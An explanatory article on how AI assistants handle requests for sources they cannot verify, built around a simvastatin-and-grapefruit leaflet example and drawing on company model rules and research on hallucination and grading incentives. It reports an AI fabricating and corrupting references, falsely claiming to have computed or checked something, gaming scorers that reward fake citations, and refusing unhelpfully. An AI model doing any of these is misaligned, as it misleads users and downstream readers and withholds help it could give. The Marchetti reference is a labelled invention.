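# How an AI assistant should respond when asked for a source it cannot verify

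## The request and the possible answers

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text they receive. People often ask them for a source, such as a paper, court judgment or book, that backs up a statement. An assistant can look for one if it has a search tool. Otherwise it must rely on what it retained from training, which is patchy for most published work. It may then give a reference with wrong details, or one to a work that doesn't exist, as confidently as it would give a correct one. Researchers call this hallucination, a term that covers any false statement a model presents as fact. The right response is less obvious than it may seem, because a user who asks for a source usually needs one, and the model's partial memory can help find it.

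### One request, five replies

Suppose a user is writing a leaflet for patients on simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. An enzyme in the gut wall, CYP3A4, normally breaks down much of each dose before it reaches the bloodstream. Grapefruit juice blocks the enzyme, so more of the drug gets through. Kiani and Imam (2007) note in *Medicinal importance of grapefruit juice and its interaction with various drugs* that, for many drugs, higher levels in the blood go with more frequent side effects. The user has written that the effect of the juice is gone a week after the last glass, and wants a peer-reviewed source for that sentence. The assistant has no search tool and says so. The user insists, because the editor will not accept the sentence without a reference.

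One suitable paper is *Duration of effect of grapefruit juice* (2000), a trial published in *Clinical Pharmacology & Therapeutics*. Ten healthy volunteers took simvastatin with water, with grapefruit juice, and then one, three and seven days after a three-day course of heavy juice drinking. At seven days, their simvastatin levels no longer differed from the levels with water. The assistant half remembers this paper, meaning that its training makes it likely to get the topic, journal and rough date right, but the authors, exact title and database number would be close to guesswork.

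It could reply in any of these ways:

- An invented reference: "Yes. See Marchetti R, Oyelaran T, Lindqvist P. Recovery of simvastatin metabolism after withdrawal of grapefruit juice. *European Journal of Clinical Pharmacology*, 2003; 59: 512–518." The journal is real. The authors, the title and the page numbers are inventions.
- A bare refusal: "I'm sorry, I can't provide a source for that."
- A hedged reference: "I'm not certain, but I think it's 'Duration of effect of grapefruit juice on simvastatin', *Clinical Pharmacology & Therapeutics*, 2000, PubMed number 10917403." The title is nearly right, the journal and year are right, and the number is a guess.
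- A search strategy: "I can't look this up from here, but PubMed should have it. Search for simvastatin and grapefruit, add 'time factors', and limit the results to clinical trials. You want a study that gave the drug on several different days after the last glass, and not only together with the juice."
- An unverified lead: "From memory, and I haven't checked this: there is a small trial in healthy volunteers that measured how long grapefruit juice goes on raising simvastatin levels. I'm fairly sure it appeared in *Clinical Pharmacology & Therapeutics* around 2000. I don't remember the authors or the exact title well enough to give them. Please find it and read at least the abstract before you cite it."

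The hedged reference and the unverified lead both express doubt. With a hedged reference, the assistant gives a complete reference and one vague warning about all of it, whereas with an unverified lead, it says where the information comes from and that nobody has checked it, and leaves out whatever it is unsure of. An assistant can also combine replies, and search directions naturally follow either a lead or a refusal.

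### How a model writes a reference from memory

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It computes how probable every possible next token is, given the text so far, and picks one of the likelier ones. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of its training, it is trained to predict the next token in existing text. It has no internal list of publications to consult. After writing a journal's name and a year, it generates the volume number the same way it generates any other text.

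That process doesn't stop when the model reaches something it hasn't learned. In pretraining, a model always has to guess the next word, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains. *Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues mathematically that this kind of training leads to errors even if the training text contains none. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but pretraining does not aim at that. References are especially prone to error because millions of them follow the same few patterns, which a model learns thoroughly, while the page numbers of any one paper may appear in the training text only a few times or never.

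Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, analyzes a reference invented by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Asked for papers on a method for ranking customers, the model supplied a 2010 article with four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. Niimi found at least two of the surnames on one real paper, the opening of the title on another and the journal's name on a third. The rest of the title and the numbers were fictitious. According to Niimi, models recall a paper's title and first author most readily, and recall its journal and volume number only if the training text mentions the paper far more often. They can also blend papers with similar titles and authors.

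Lilja, Neuvonen and Neuvonen (2004), in *Effects of regular consumption of grapefruit juice on the pharmacokinetics of simvastatin*, studied the same drug and juice as the earlier grapefruit trial, again in ten volunteers. Two of the three researchers had worked on that trial. A model could easily attach the title of one paper to the journal and year of the other.

Developers train assistants to say when they don't know something, which often works but sometimes fails. Anthropic's researchers found a possible explanation by looking inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. They describe a default tendency to decline, which signs of familiarity switch off. In one example from their Transformer Circuits Thread, the model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a famous AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he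 did not write. They think the familiar name suppressed the "can't answer" response even though the model had no paper to go with it, but they caution that they have traced only part of the mechanism. If they are right, the dangerous requests are those where the model recognizes the subject but doesn't know a specific source. A request about grapefruit juice and simvastatin could be one of these, because the pairing is widely discussed.

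So a well-formed reference is no evidence that the work exists, because a model gets the form right whether or not it has a real work to cite. This holds even when the reference includes an exact identifier. The most common identifier is the DOI, a string of characters that a publisher registers for each article. *Numbering*, a chapter of the DOI Foundation's handbook, calls the DOI an "opaque string" from which nobody can infer anything definite. The foundation's *Considerations about the Use of Check Digits in DOI Names* explains that a DOI also has no check digit. A book's ISBN does have one, computed from the other digits, so a made-up ISBN usually fails the check. Many DOIs nevertheless have parts that a model can guess. The DOI for the 2000 trial contains the letters "mcp", evidently a code for the journal, then the year, then six digits. A model that has seen many DOIs from that journal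 could write all of it correctly except the six digits, which identify the article.

PubMed numbers are worse in one respect, because almost any plausible number belongs to some paper. PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, assigns them in sequence, according to the University Library Zurich's *PMID (PubMed Identifier)*. The number in the hedged reply therefore probably leads to a real article about something else.

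After pretraining, developers usually apply reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a human rater or a scoring program gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The reward depends on what the scorer can see. Naboulsi (2026) observes in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that a fake reference looks just as well supported as a real one to a scorer who does not look references up.

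### Four questions inside "verify"

When an assistant says that it cannot verify a source, or a user asks it to, the word can stand for four separate questions.

A reference is fabricated if no existing work has the title given, as with the Marchetti paper. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) use the same test in *Fabricated citations*, their audit of biomedical papers.

A corrupted reference points to a real work but gets a detail wrong, such as a coauthor, the year or the identifier. The reference in the hedged reply is corrupted because its PubMed number is wrong. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, singles out references that carry another paper's valid identifier and calls the effect "false verifiability". A reader who clicks the link sees a genuine paper and may not notice that it is the wrong one.

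A reference can be real and correct in every detail and still not support the user's claim. The 2004 paper doesn't support the leaflet's claim because Lilja and colleagues gave simvastatin with the juice on the third day of drinking it, and never on a later day, so their results cannot show when the effect ends. Support also depends on how the user has worded the claim. The 2000 trial supports "gone after a week" but contradicts "gone by the next day", since 24 hours after the last glass the peak level of the drug was still 2.4 times the level with water. At three days the peak was 1.5 times as high, a difference that could have been chance in a group of ten, so the trial is not strong enough evidence for a leaflet to say "three days".

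The fourth question is whether the assistant checked the reference, while the first three concern the reference itself. "I've confirmed this on PubMed" is false if the assistant has no access to PubMed, even if every detail of the reference is correct. Models do make false claims about what they have done. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no sign of any calculation inside the model.

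Sources differ on where to draw these lines. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) has three levels that correspond closely to fabricated, corrupted and unsupportive. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check references, counts a reference as hallucinated if no real source matches it on all the essential details, which puts fabricated and corrupted references in one class. Topaz and colleagues, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, treat a real work with the wrong identifier as a mere reference error. Ansari classifies as partial corruption a reference that lists nine real researchers, who did publish a paper together in 2020, under a title that none of their papers has. By the test of the title, that reference is a fabrication. Two correct counts of "fake references" can therefore differ a good deal.

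An incomplete reference is different from a false one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research, does not class a reference as hallucinated for leaving out authors or a venue, as long as the details it gives are correct and a reader can identify the work. The unverified lead relies on this distinction, since it leaves out many details and makes few claims that could be wrong.

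### No tool, an empty search, a document in hand

An assistant's search tools and documents determine which of the four questions it can answer. With neither, a situation researchers call closed-book, it can answer the first three only from memory. The answer to the fourth is always no, and an honest reply cannot imply otherwise.

An assistant that has searched and found nothing can at least report where it looked and for what. How much the empty result means depends on the database. PubMed covers clinical pharmacology well, so if an exact title from a major journal in 2000 brings up nothing, the title is probably wrong. The same result for a recent workshop paper or a hospital's internal report means very little. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, check references against the OpenAlex catalogue and allow for the possibility that it has not yet added a missing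 work. The search terms may also have been poor. The assistant can therefore accurately say "I found no match", but "no such paper exists" usually claims too much. The worst response is to answer from memory without saying so. This can happen even with a search tool, because models with search still rely heavily on memory, as Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) argue in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*.

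With the document in hand, the assistant can copy the title and authors from the first page and compare the text with the claim. A model can still garble details while handling them, a risk that *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out for models connected directly to a database. Anthropic's help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* warns that Claude can display convincing quotations with no basis in fact, and advises users to open the web pages Claude cites. Having a document also doesn't let the assistant check the sources that the document cites. If the user uploads the review by Kiani and Imam, the assistant can confirm that the review says about 30 per cent of the juice's effect on the enzyme is still detectable after 24 hours. But it has not seen the studies that the review cites for the figure, and if it gives one of them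 as a source, it has checked neither the citation details nor whether the study supports the figure.

### Why a hedge does not rescue a precise identifier

The hedged reply is honest in a sense, since the model's knowledge of the paper is uncertain. But from "I'm not certain, but I think", the user can't tell whether the doubt applies to the paper's existence, its year, or whether the trial's findings match the leaflet. The journal and year are sound and the PubMed number is worthless, but a reader would more likely guess the reverse. People rarely know an eight-digit number by heart, so including one suggests that somebody copied it from the record.

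If the number leads to an unrelated paper, a hurried user may see a real PubMed page and be satisfied, or may conclude that the assistant invented the trial and give up on it, even though it exists and would have been suitable. The user may also make the second mistake if the number leads nowhere. The assistant's hedge is lost too when the user pastes the title, journal and number into the leaflet's source list without the "I think".

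Expressing stronger doubt would do little about this, because the user could still copy the number. The user loses almost nothing if the assistant leaves the number out, because a guessed identifier doesn't help them find the paper, and the drug, the juice, the journal and the approximate year are enough for a PubMed search.

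## What developers' published rules ask for

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each publish a long document about how they want their models to behave. These documents are good evidence of what the companies intend but much weaker evidence of what the models do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's rulebook, the Model Spec, as a target that is usually up to three months ahead of the models. It gives several reasons why a model may miss that target. For example, training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach something that contradicts the rules. The second reason matters most for references, because scorers who don't look them up can reward invented ones. Askell and Carlsmith similarly warn in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document, that Claude's behavior may not always match the ideals they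 describe.

OpenAI revises the Model Spec often. The rules and examples discussed here come from the October 27, 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in December 2025 mainly added principles for teenage users. Another in August 2026 clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced a larger revision that reorganizes the rules around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of the five is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

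Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The 2025 rules are therefore probably a fair guide to what OpenAI wants now, though individual examples may have changed. OpenAI still cautions that its models in public use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*).

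### OpenAI's ranking of answers

In its guidance on expressing uncertainty, OpenAI ranks five outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

The invented Marchetti paper is a confident wrong answer. The bare refusal and the search strategy both count as no answer because neither names a source, although the search strategy is far more useful. The unverified lead is a hedged right answer because the journal did publish such a trial in 2000. If there were no such trial, the same words would be a hedged wrong answer, which OpenAI ranks below a refusal. The hedged reference does not fit clearly into any of these categories because its journal and year are right but its PubMed number is wrong.

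OpenAI also advises a model that is unsure about an important part of its answer to use a tool, hedge appropriately, or explain that it can't answer confidently. If it is unsure only about a minor detail, it can leave the detail out. It should express more doubt when it is less certain or when a mistake would have worse consequences for the user. A leaflet for patients calls for considerable caution because readers may act on it.

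OpenAI recommends round numbers and words such as "about" for uncertain quantities. For example, a model may answer "over 100" but not "127" when asked how many species of large animal died out in the last ice age. An assistant can likewise give a publication year as "around 2000". But a PubMed number can't be usefully approximated, so the assistant can only give it or leave it out.

In several of its examples, OpenAI treats too much caution as a failure. In one, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI rejects the guess that it looks like ibuprofen and also rejects "I can't answer that". It accepts a reply that says the label is hard to read and asks for the name of the drug. In another, a user asks why one company wants to buy a second. A model may report what others have suggested and add that neither company has confirmed it, but answering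 that it's "hard to say" breaks the rules. By this standard, the bare refusal to the leaflet writer is also a failure, even though "no answer" is only third in the ranking.

### Two hashes and a DOI

Of these examples, the two about MD5 come closest to involving a reference. MD5 is a formula that turns any text into a string of 32 characters called a hash. Changing one letter of the text changes the whole string unpredictably, so a model can't guess a hash from its general pattern. It has to have memorized the hash or run the calculation, which is long, though an ordinary computer program can do it instantly.

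The first user asks for the hash of "hello", which appears in many programming tutorials. OpenAI accepts the correct hash, either alone or with an explanation that the string is widespread on the web and the model is recalling it. It rates the correct hash preceded by "If I remember correctly" as having "minor issues", presumably because the doubt is unnecessary. It treats any other hash as a violation.

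The second user asks for the hash of "gremlin", which the model has not memorized. OpenAI wants the model to say that it isn't sure and to recommend a program that computes hashes. It rejects two answers that give the hash of "hello" instead. It considers the answer without "I believe" in front worse than the one with it, but accepts neither. Both give a real hash that belongs to a different word, which is much like putting another paper's PubMed number on a reference.

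If a paper is so famous that its DOI appears on thousands of web pages, a model may well have memorized the DOI and can give it. The DOI of the grapefruit trial is far rarer, and a DOI with one wrong digit is as useless as a wrong hash. The equivalent of the accepted "gremlin" answer would be "I'm not sure of the DOI. You can find the paper in PubMed and copy it from the record."

The comparison works for identifiers but not for the rest of a reference. The user who wants a hash already has the word and needs only the name of a tool from the model. The leaflet writer doesn't know which paper to look for, so a partial memory of its subject, journal and date is valuable, whereas a partial memory of the hash of "gremlin" would help no one. The two hashes are also easy cases because the model either knows the answer or can't know it, while the grapefruit trial is somewhere in between. Mowshowitz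 similarly complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 version have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

OpenAI also ranks these answers by whether the hash is right, but the model has only some degree of confidence about that when it answers. A rule it can follow has to be based on that confidence rather than on the outcome.

### Anthropic's honesty standards

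Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They give the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotions, even when that doesn't serve the person. The model might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the user, and act that way in other situations. A flat ban on naming sources from memory could plausibly have the same effect. They concede that judgment is harder to predict and evaluate than obedience to a clear rule.

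They therefore describe qualities that an honest model should have, and several apply to references. One is calibration, which means that Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has. The invented reference clearly fails this test. The hedged reference also fails, because it expresses too little confidence in the journal and too much in the PubMed number. The unverified lead is better calibrated, because "fairly sure" applies only to the journal and date.

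Claude should also be non-deceptive. Askell and Carlsmith write that deception can also occur through technically true statements, selective emphasis and "misleading implicature", meaning a false conclusion that a listener will naturally draw from what the speaker leaves unstated. "Here's a paper I found on this" implies that Claude ran a search, and so does an exact PubMed number. The bare refusal "I can't provide a source for that" could also mislead, since the user may conclude that no source exists and that the sentence in the leaflet is wrong.

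Deception in this sense requires an attempt to create a false impression. If a model produces a false reference with no internal sign that it is false, the model may not have tried to deceive anyone. It has still broken the rule on calibration, because it expressed unfounded confidence. It is hard to tell from the reply whether an invented source is a lie, but it violates the constitution either way.

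Forthrightness means volunteering information the user would probably want. It counts against the bare refusal, which withholds everything the assistant remembers, and to a lesser extent against the search strategy, which doesn't mention the journal or the date. It also applies after a source is found. If the leaflet had said the effect is gone by the next day, the writer would want to hear that the evidence points the other way, even though they asked only for a reference. Askell and Carlsmith treat this duty as weaker than the duty not to deceive, so it could never justify filling in the missing authors.

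They also warn against epistemic cowardice, which is giving deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or to placate someone. A model comes close to this if it can probably identify where a paper appeared but offers only general remarks about the importance of reliable sources, to avoid being caught in an error. It isn't cowardly for a model to say it has no information to offer when that is true.

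The constitution also warns more generally that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" from Anthropic's point of view. Being unhelpful usually has a downside, although it is sometimes justified. Askell and Carlsmith don't want an assistant to help in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". But helpfulness isn't a reason to invent anything, because they place honesty under ethics, which generally takes priority over helpfulness when the two conflict.

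### An instruction about identifiers

A more specific rule is in the system prompt, the set of instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its website and mobile apps. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated September 1, has two sentences that apply to references. If Claude states "a URL, ID, specific figure, name, or fact" that it can't verify, it should say so at the same time. If it has "no real basis" for one, it should say it doesn't know.

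Together these rules come close to describing the unverified lead. The assistant has some basis for the journal and approximate year, so it can give them with a warning. It has no real basis for the PubMed number or the authors' names, so it should leave them out and say that it doesn't know them. The warning also has to appear next to the detail it applies to. OpenAI's rule is looser and lets a model explain its uncertainty either next to the doubtful part or at the end of the answer. A list of ten remembered papers with one general warning at the end could satisfy OpenAI's rule but would be unlikely to satisfy Anthropic's.

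Under another instruction in the same prompt, when Claude recalls something but isn't certain it is "true and on-point", it should admit the doubt and suggest turning on web search. The word "on-point" extends the rule to references that don't support the claim they are cited for, which would be the case for the 2004 paper by Lilja and colleagues if it were cited in the leaflet.

The two companies seem to disagree about the memorized identifier. OpenAI accepts the bare hash of "hello" and rates an answer slightly lower if it adds a needless "if I remember correctly". Anthropic's prompt, as worded, requires Claude to flag any identifier it can't verify. The size of the disagreement depends on what "verify" means. If it means looking something up, an assistant without a search tool can't verify anything and would have to attach a warning to every fact, including the capital of France. Anthropic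 can hardly want that, so the instruction presumably exempts facts the model can recall reliably. But then the model has to judge how reliable its recall is, and it would give a falsely remembered DOI without a warning if it were confident in it.

The prompt applies only in Anthropic's own apps. A company that builds a product on Claude writes its own instructions and may leave these out.

### When the user says "just give me something"

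The leaflet writer has already insisted once, and an editor is waiting. Whether further pressure changes anything depends on which rule is involved. OpenAI's advice on expressing uncertainty is a "guideline", the weakest level of rule in the Model Spec. The context of a conversation can override a guideline implicitly. Truthfulness is a stronger default. OpenAI explains that only an explicit instruction can override it, so that the mood of a conversation doesn't affect how truthful a model is.

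An impatient user might therefore get a shorter warning, but "just give me something" almost certainly means a real reference and isn't an explicit request for a false one. OpenAI's rule against flattery leads to the same answer, because the facts in a reply shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. If a model can't do what someone asks, OpenAI wants it to say so and then do as much as it can. Here the model would repeat that it has no checked reference, then give the lead and directions for the search.

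However, the user can change how much risk is reasonable. If a user says, "I'll look up whatever you give me, so tell me anything you half remember," it is sensible for the assistant to offer weaker leads, because the user knows they are weak and has agreed to check them.

A user might instead ask Claude to make up a realistic reference to get the leaflet past the editor. The user asked for a fake and so isn't deceived, but the editor and the patients would be. A rule about honesty toward the user therefore doesn't settle this case. Askell and Carlsmith apply their honesty standards to what Claude itself asserts, and treat requests for help in deceiving other people as questions about harm. On that basis Claude should refuse, because the fake would make the medical advice seem better supported than it is.

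Pressure can also come from a developer, such as a company that builds a health app on a model and instructs it to end every answer with a reference. A developer's instructions outrank a user's in OpenAI's system, but this one is about the answer's format and doesn't explicitly ask for falsehood. If the model has no genuine reference, it should leave the reference out or write that it has none.

### Fiction and satire

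Both companies allow invention that misleads nobody. OpenAI says that inaccurate facts may not be errors outside a factual context, as in creative writing, and that an untrue statement isn't necessarily dishonest if it is unlikely to mislead the user. Askell and Carlsmith apply the honesty standards only to sincere assertions, in which Claude claims in its own voice that something is true, and not to performative ones, which both sides know don't directly express Claude's views.

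So a novelist can have a list of publications for a fictional pharmacologist, and a humorist can have a parody of a medical paper with forty absurd footnotes. Marchetti, Oyelaran and Lindqvist would be acceptable in either. In the prompt for its own apps, Anthropic also tells Claude to avoid creative writing about real, named public figures and persuasive writing that attributes fictional quotes to them. A satirical bibliography that credits a famous living scientist with a ridiculous paper would therefore probably not be allowed there.

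Requests are difficult when the user and the assistant may not both know that the references are fictional. A teacher who asks for a sample student essay "with realistic references" may want to show a class how to format a reference, in which case invented ones will do, or may expect real papers that the students can look up. The exception depends on both sides knowing that the references are invented, so the assistant should say that they are, or use obvious placeholders such as "Author, Year, Title of article". A placeholder also remains obviously false if somebody copies it into another document.

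### How likely a lead must be

These rules don't permit the Marchetti reference in the leaflet on any reading. Both companies disapprove of a model refusing when it has something useful to offer, and both allow it to offer an unverified lead. Neither specifies how good the model's memory has to be before a lead is better than no answer.

OpenAI's ranking doesn't establish how likely a lead must be to be right before an assistant should offer it. It places a hedged right answer above no answer and a hedged wrong answer below, but doesn't show by how much. Two people could keep the same order but score the five outcomes differently, so that one would offer a lead with more than one chance in ten of being right and the other would require nine in ten. Anthropic's "no real basis" sets a minimum, but a model could have some basis for a lead and still be wrong most of the time.

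The ranking also places all hedged wrong answers at the same level, however much trouble they cause the user. A wrong lead to an article in a major medical journal wastes a few minutes, because a PubMed search will soon show that the article doesn't exist, but someone looking for a chapter in an out-of-print book could spend a day at a library and may still be unsure whether the chapter exists.

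## When a lead is worth giving, and when a reward favours invention

The companies' rules don't specify how likely a remembered source must be to be correct before an assistant should offer it. That depends on how much a correct source helps the user and how much a wrong one hurts. Simple arithmetic relates these quantities and shows why some ways of scoring a model during training favour invented references.

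### The answer threshold

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, and deducts k points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points if it gives that answer. This beats the zero it would get for declining whenever

p > k / (1 + k)

The fraction on the right is the answer threshold. Say the assistant could write out a complete reference to the grapefruit trial of 2000, with title and authors, and had a 30 per cent chance of getting it right. Its best choice depends on the penalty:

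| Penalty k | Answer threshold | Expected score at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.8 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −6.0 |

The assistant's memory is equally good in every row, but it should write the reference when there is no penalty and decline when the penalty is above about 0.43.

A grader can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for declining. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and declining 0.75, the model should again answer only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

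### Why right-or-wrong grading favors guessing

*Why language models hallucinate*, by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, applies this reasoning to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Because wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is also zero, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". In the paper's example, a model that always guesses scores higher than one that has the same knowledge but admits when it is unsure.

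The same four researchers later published a revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They examined ten widely used tests and found that nine grade this way. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model marks replies out of ten. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't meaningfully help, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An invented source could therefore outscore an honest "I don't know" there too.

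They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right but only 20.8 per cent wrong, because it declined 63.2 per cent. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but deducting even a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

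Test scores affect a model even if nobody uses the test as a training reward. As Kalai and colleagues point out, developers rely on scores when they choose data, training methods and which model to release. This link is plausible, but it is the least documented part of the argument. The mathematics can show which behavior earns the most points under a given grading system, but not how much of the guessing in real models comes from developers pursuing those points.

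### Facts seen only once

Grading explains at most why guessing persists. The 2025 paper's proof that pretraining itself leads to errors starts from the task of judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can be used to do this roughly, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some cutoff. The paper proves that a model that often misjudges statements this way must also write false ones, at roughly twice the rate or more.

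A model cannot make good judgments about some facts. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so if the date never appeared in the training text, the model has no basis for choosing the right date over the 364 wrong ones.

To estimate how many such gaps a model has, the paper borrows a method from Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 sightings, and 200 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet recorded is about 20 per cent. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many facts the text lacks. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

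The result holds only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Pretraining pushes a model toward this, but later training doesn't necessarily preserve it. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers that says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, so the errors are inevitable only for certain kinds of model.

Kalai and colleagues advise against applying the seen-once result directly to invented references. People usually mention a publication many times, on personal web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so few publications should appear only once. Yet references are a notorious source of hallucinations, and the researchers suggest this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The seen-once result may still fit some details in a reference. Every paper that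 cites the grapefruit trial prints its title, but far fewer print its PubMed number.

### Telling the model the penalty

The 2025 paper proposes writing the penalty into each question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75 per cent confident because a mistake loses 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty at 75 per cent as 2, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.) Deducting marks for errors is an old idea, and India's JEE entrance exam does it. Students in such exams know the rule, but test designers who penalize a model's errors have mostly not told the model. Without a stated penalty, a cautious model and a bold one can both be reasonable, and which one scores better depends on the size of the undisclosed penalty.

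The paper also argues that the well-known tests should include these penalties, and that a separate hallucination test would do little as long as the scores that attract attention still reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice, compare the answers, and decline if they disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models, but under ordinary grading it also reduced accuracy, in Gemini's case from 71 to 61 per cent. A developer who cares about accuracy would therefore reject a method that makes the model more honest. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty. The comparison is less telling at a penalty of zero, because the researchers then had the model pick the better of its two answers and never decline.

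Stating the penalty did not by itself make the models careful enough. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero without the double-checking method, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

Real users rarely state a penalty for a wrong answer, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The leaflet writer asked for a peer-reviewed source and did not say how much harm a false one could do. An assistant would have to infer that from the fact that patients will read the leaflet.

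### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the argument outright. They hold that a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, only continues patterns in text. In their view, it has no representation of the limits of its knowledge, so it can't tell when to decline. They argue that better incentives may make it guess less often but would not remove the cause. They favor an outside program that checks each claim against a store of facts and makes the model decline if one fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their experiments.

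The success of an outside check doesn't show that incentives are useless, and GPT-5-mini's results are evidence against the strong version of the objection. When Kalai and colleagues told the model always to guess, it answered nearly every question and got 22 per cent of its answers right. When it was free to decline, it answered 37 per cent of the questions and got 43 per cent of those right. If it had declined at random, its accuracy would have stayed near 22 per cent. The model could evidently tell its better guesses from its worse ones to some extent, though more than half of the answers it chose to give were still wrong.

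*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a position between the two. It argues that a baseline of errors comes from limits that no training can remove, and that grading and rewards then amplify these errors. This seems the most defensible reading of the evidence so far.

The evidence that rewards cause models to fabricate references is incomplete. Naboulsi compared open models at successive stages of training and found that most of the rise in fabricated references had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which a model imitates example answers and nobody scores the answers it writes itself. Naboulsi concludes that rewards are a possible but unproven cause, and that proof would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

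Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) raise a different objection in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They argue that the three categories of right, wrong and declined leave out a useful option, which is to give an uncertain answer and say that it is uncertain. They call an error with a suitable hedge "a hypothesis offered for consideration", which describes an unverified lead well. The value of such a lead depends on whether the user considers it and what they then do with it.

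### What a lead is worth to the user

The calculation that follows is an illustration with made-up numbers. Suppose that a lead is right with probability p and is worth V to the user if it is right. Checking it costs the user c. A share u of users don't check, and each false lead that goes unchecked costs H. The average value of the lead is then

pV − (1 − u)c − u(1 − p)H

A correct lead is worth V whether or not the user checks it. Users who check lose c every time, and false leads harm only users who don't check.

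Let p be 0.3, V 10, c 1 and H 30. The harm is three times the benefit because a false reference in a patient leaflet is worse than no reference. The value of the lead is then 2 − 20u. If everyone checks, the lead is worth 2. It breaks even when 10 per cent of users don't check, and if half of them don't, it does 8 units of net harm on average. The assistant may have said the same thing, with the same accuracy, in all three cases.

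The formula can also be turned around to find how likely a lead must be before it is worth giving:

| Share of users who don't check | Lowest p worth offering |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 0.75 |

The bottom row matches the answer threshold for a penalty of 3. If nobody checks, a lead is the same as an answer, and k is the harm of a false lead divided by the value of a right one. If everybody checks, a false lead only wastes the time spent on it, so a lead is worth giving if it has a one in ten chance of being right. A grader who deducts 3 points for every wrong lead is therefore treating all users as if they would publish the lead without checking it.

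A hedge such as "I haven't checked this" improves the outcome only if it persuades some users to check the lead or ignore it when they otherwise wouldn't, because it doesn't make the lead any more likely to be right. The value of the lead depends heavily on how many users the hedge persuades, and that has to be found by observation.

Declining counts as zero in this calculation. That overrates a bare refusal, which can mislead the leaflet writer or lead them to copy a reference from an unreliable website.

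A search strategy can be worth much more than zero. Suppose we subtract 2 for the user's time, since following the directions takes longer than checking one lead, and the search finds a suitable source in half of cases. The strategy is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. That is more than the lead is worth even if every user checks it, and the user has no false reference to copy.

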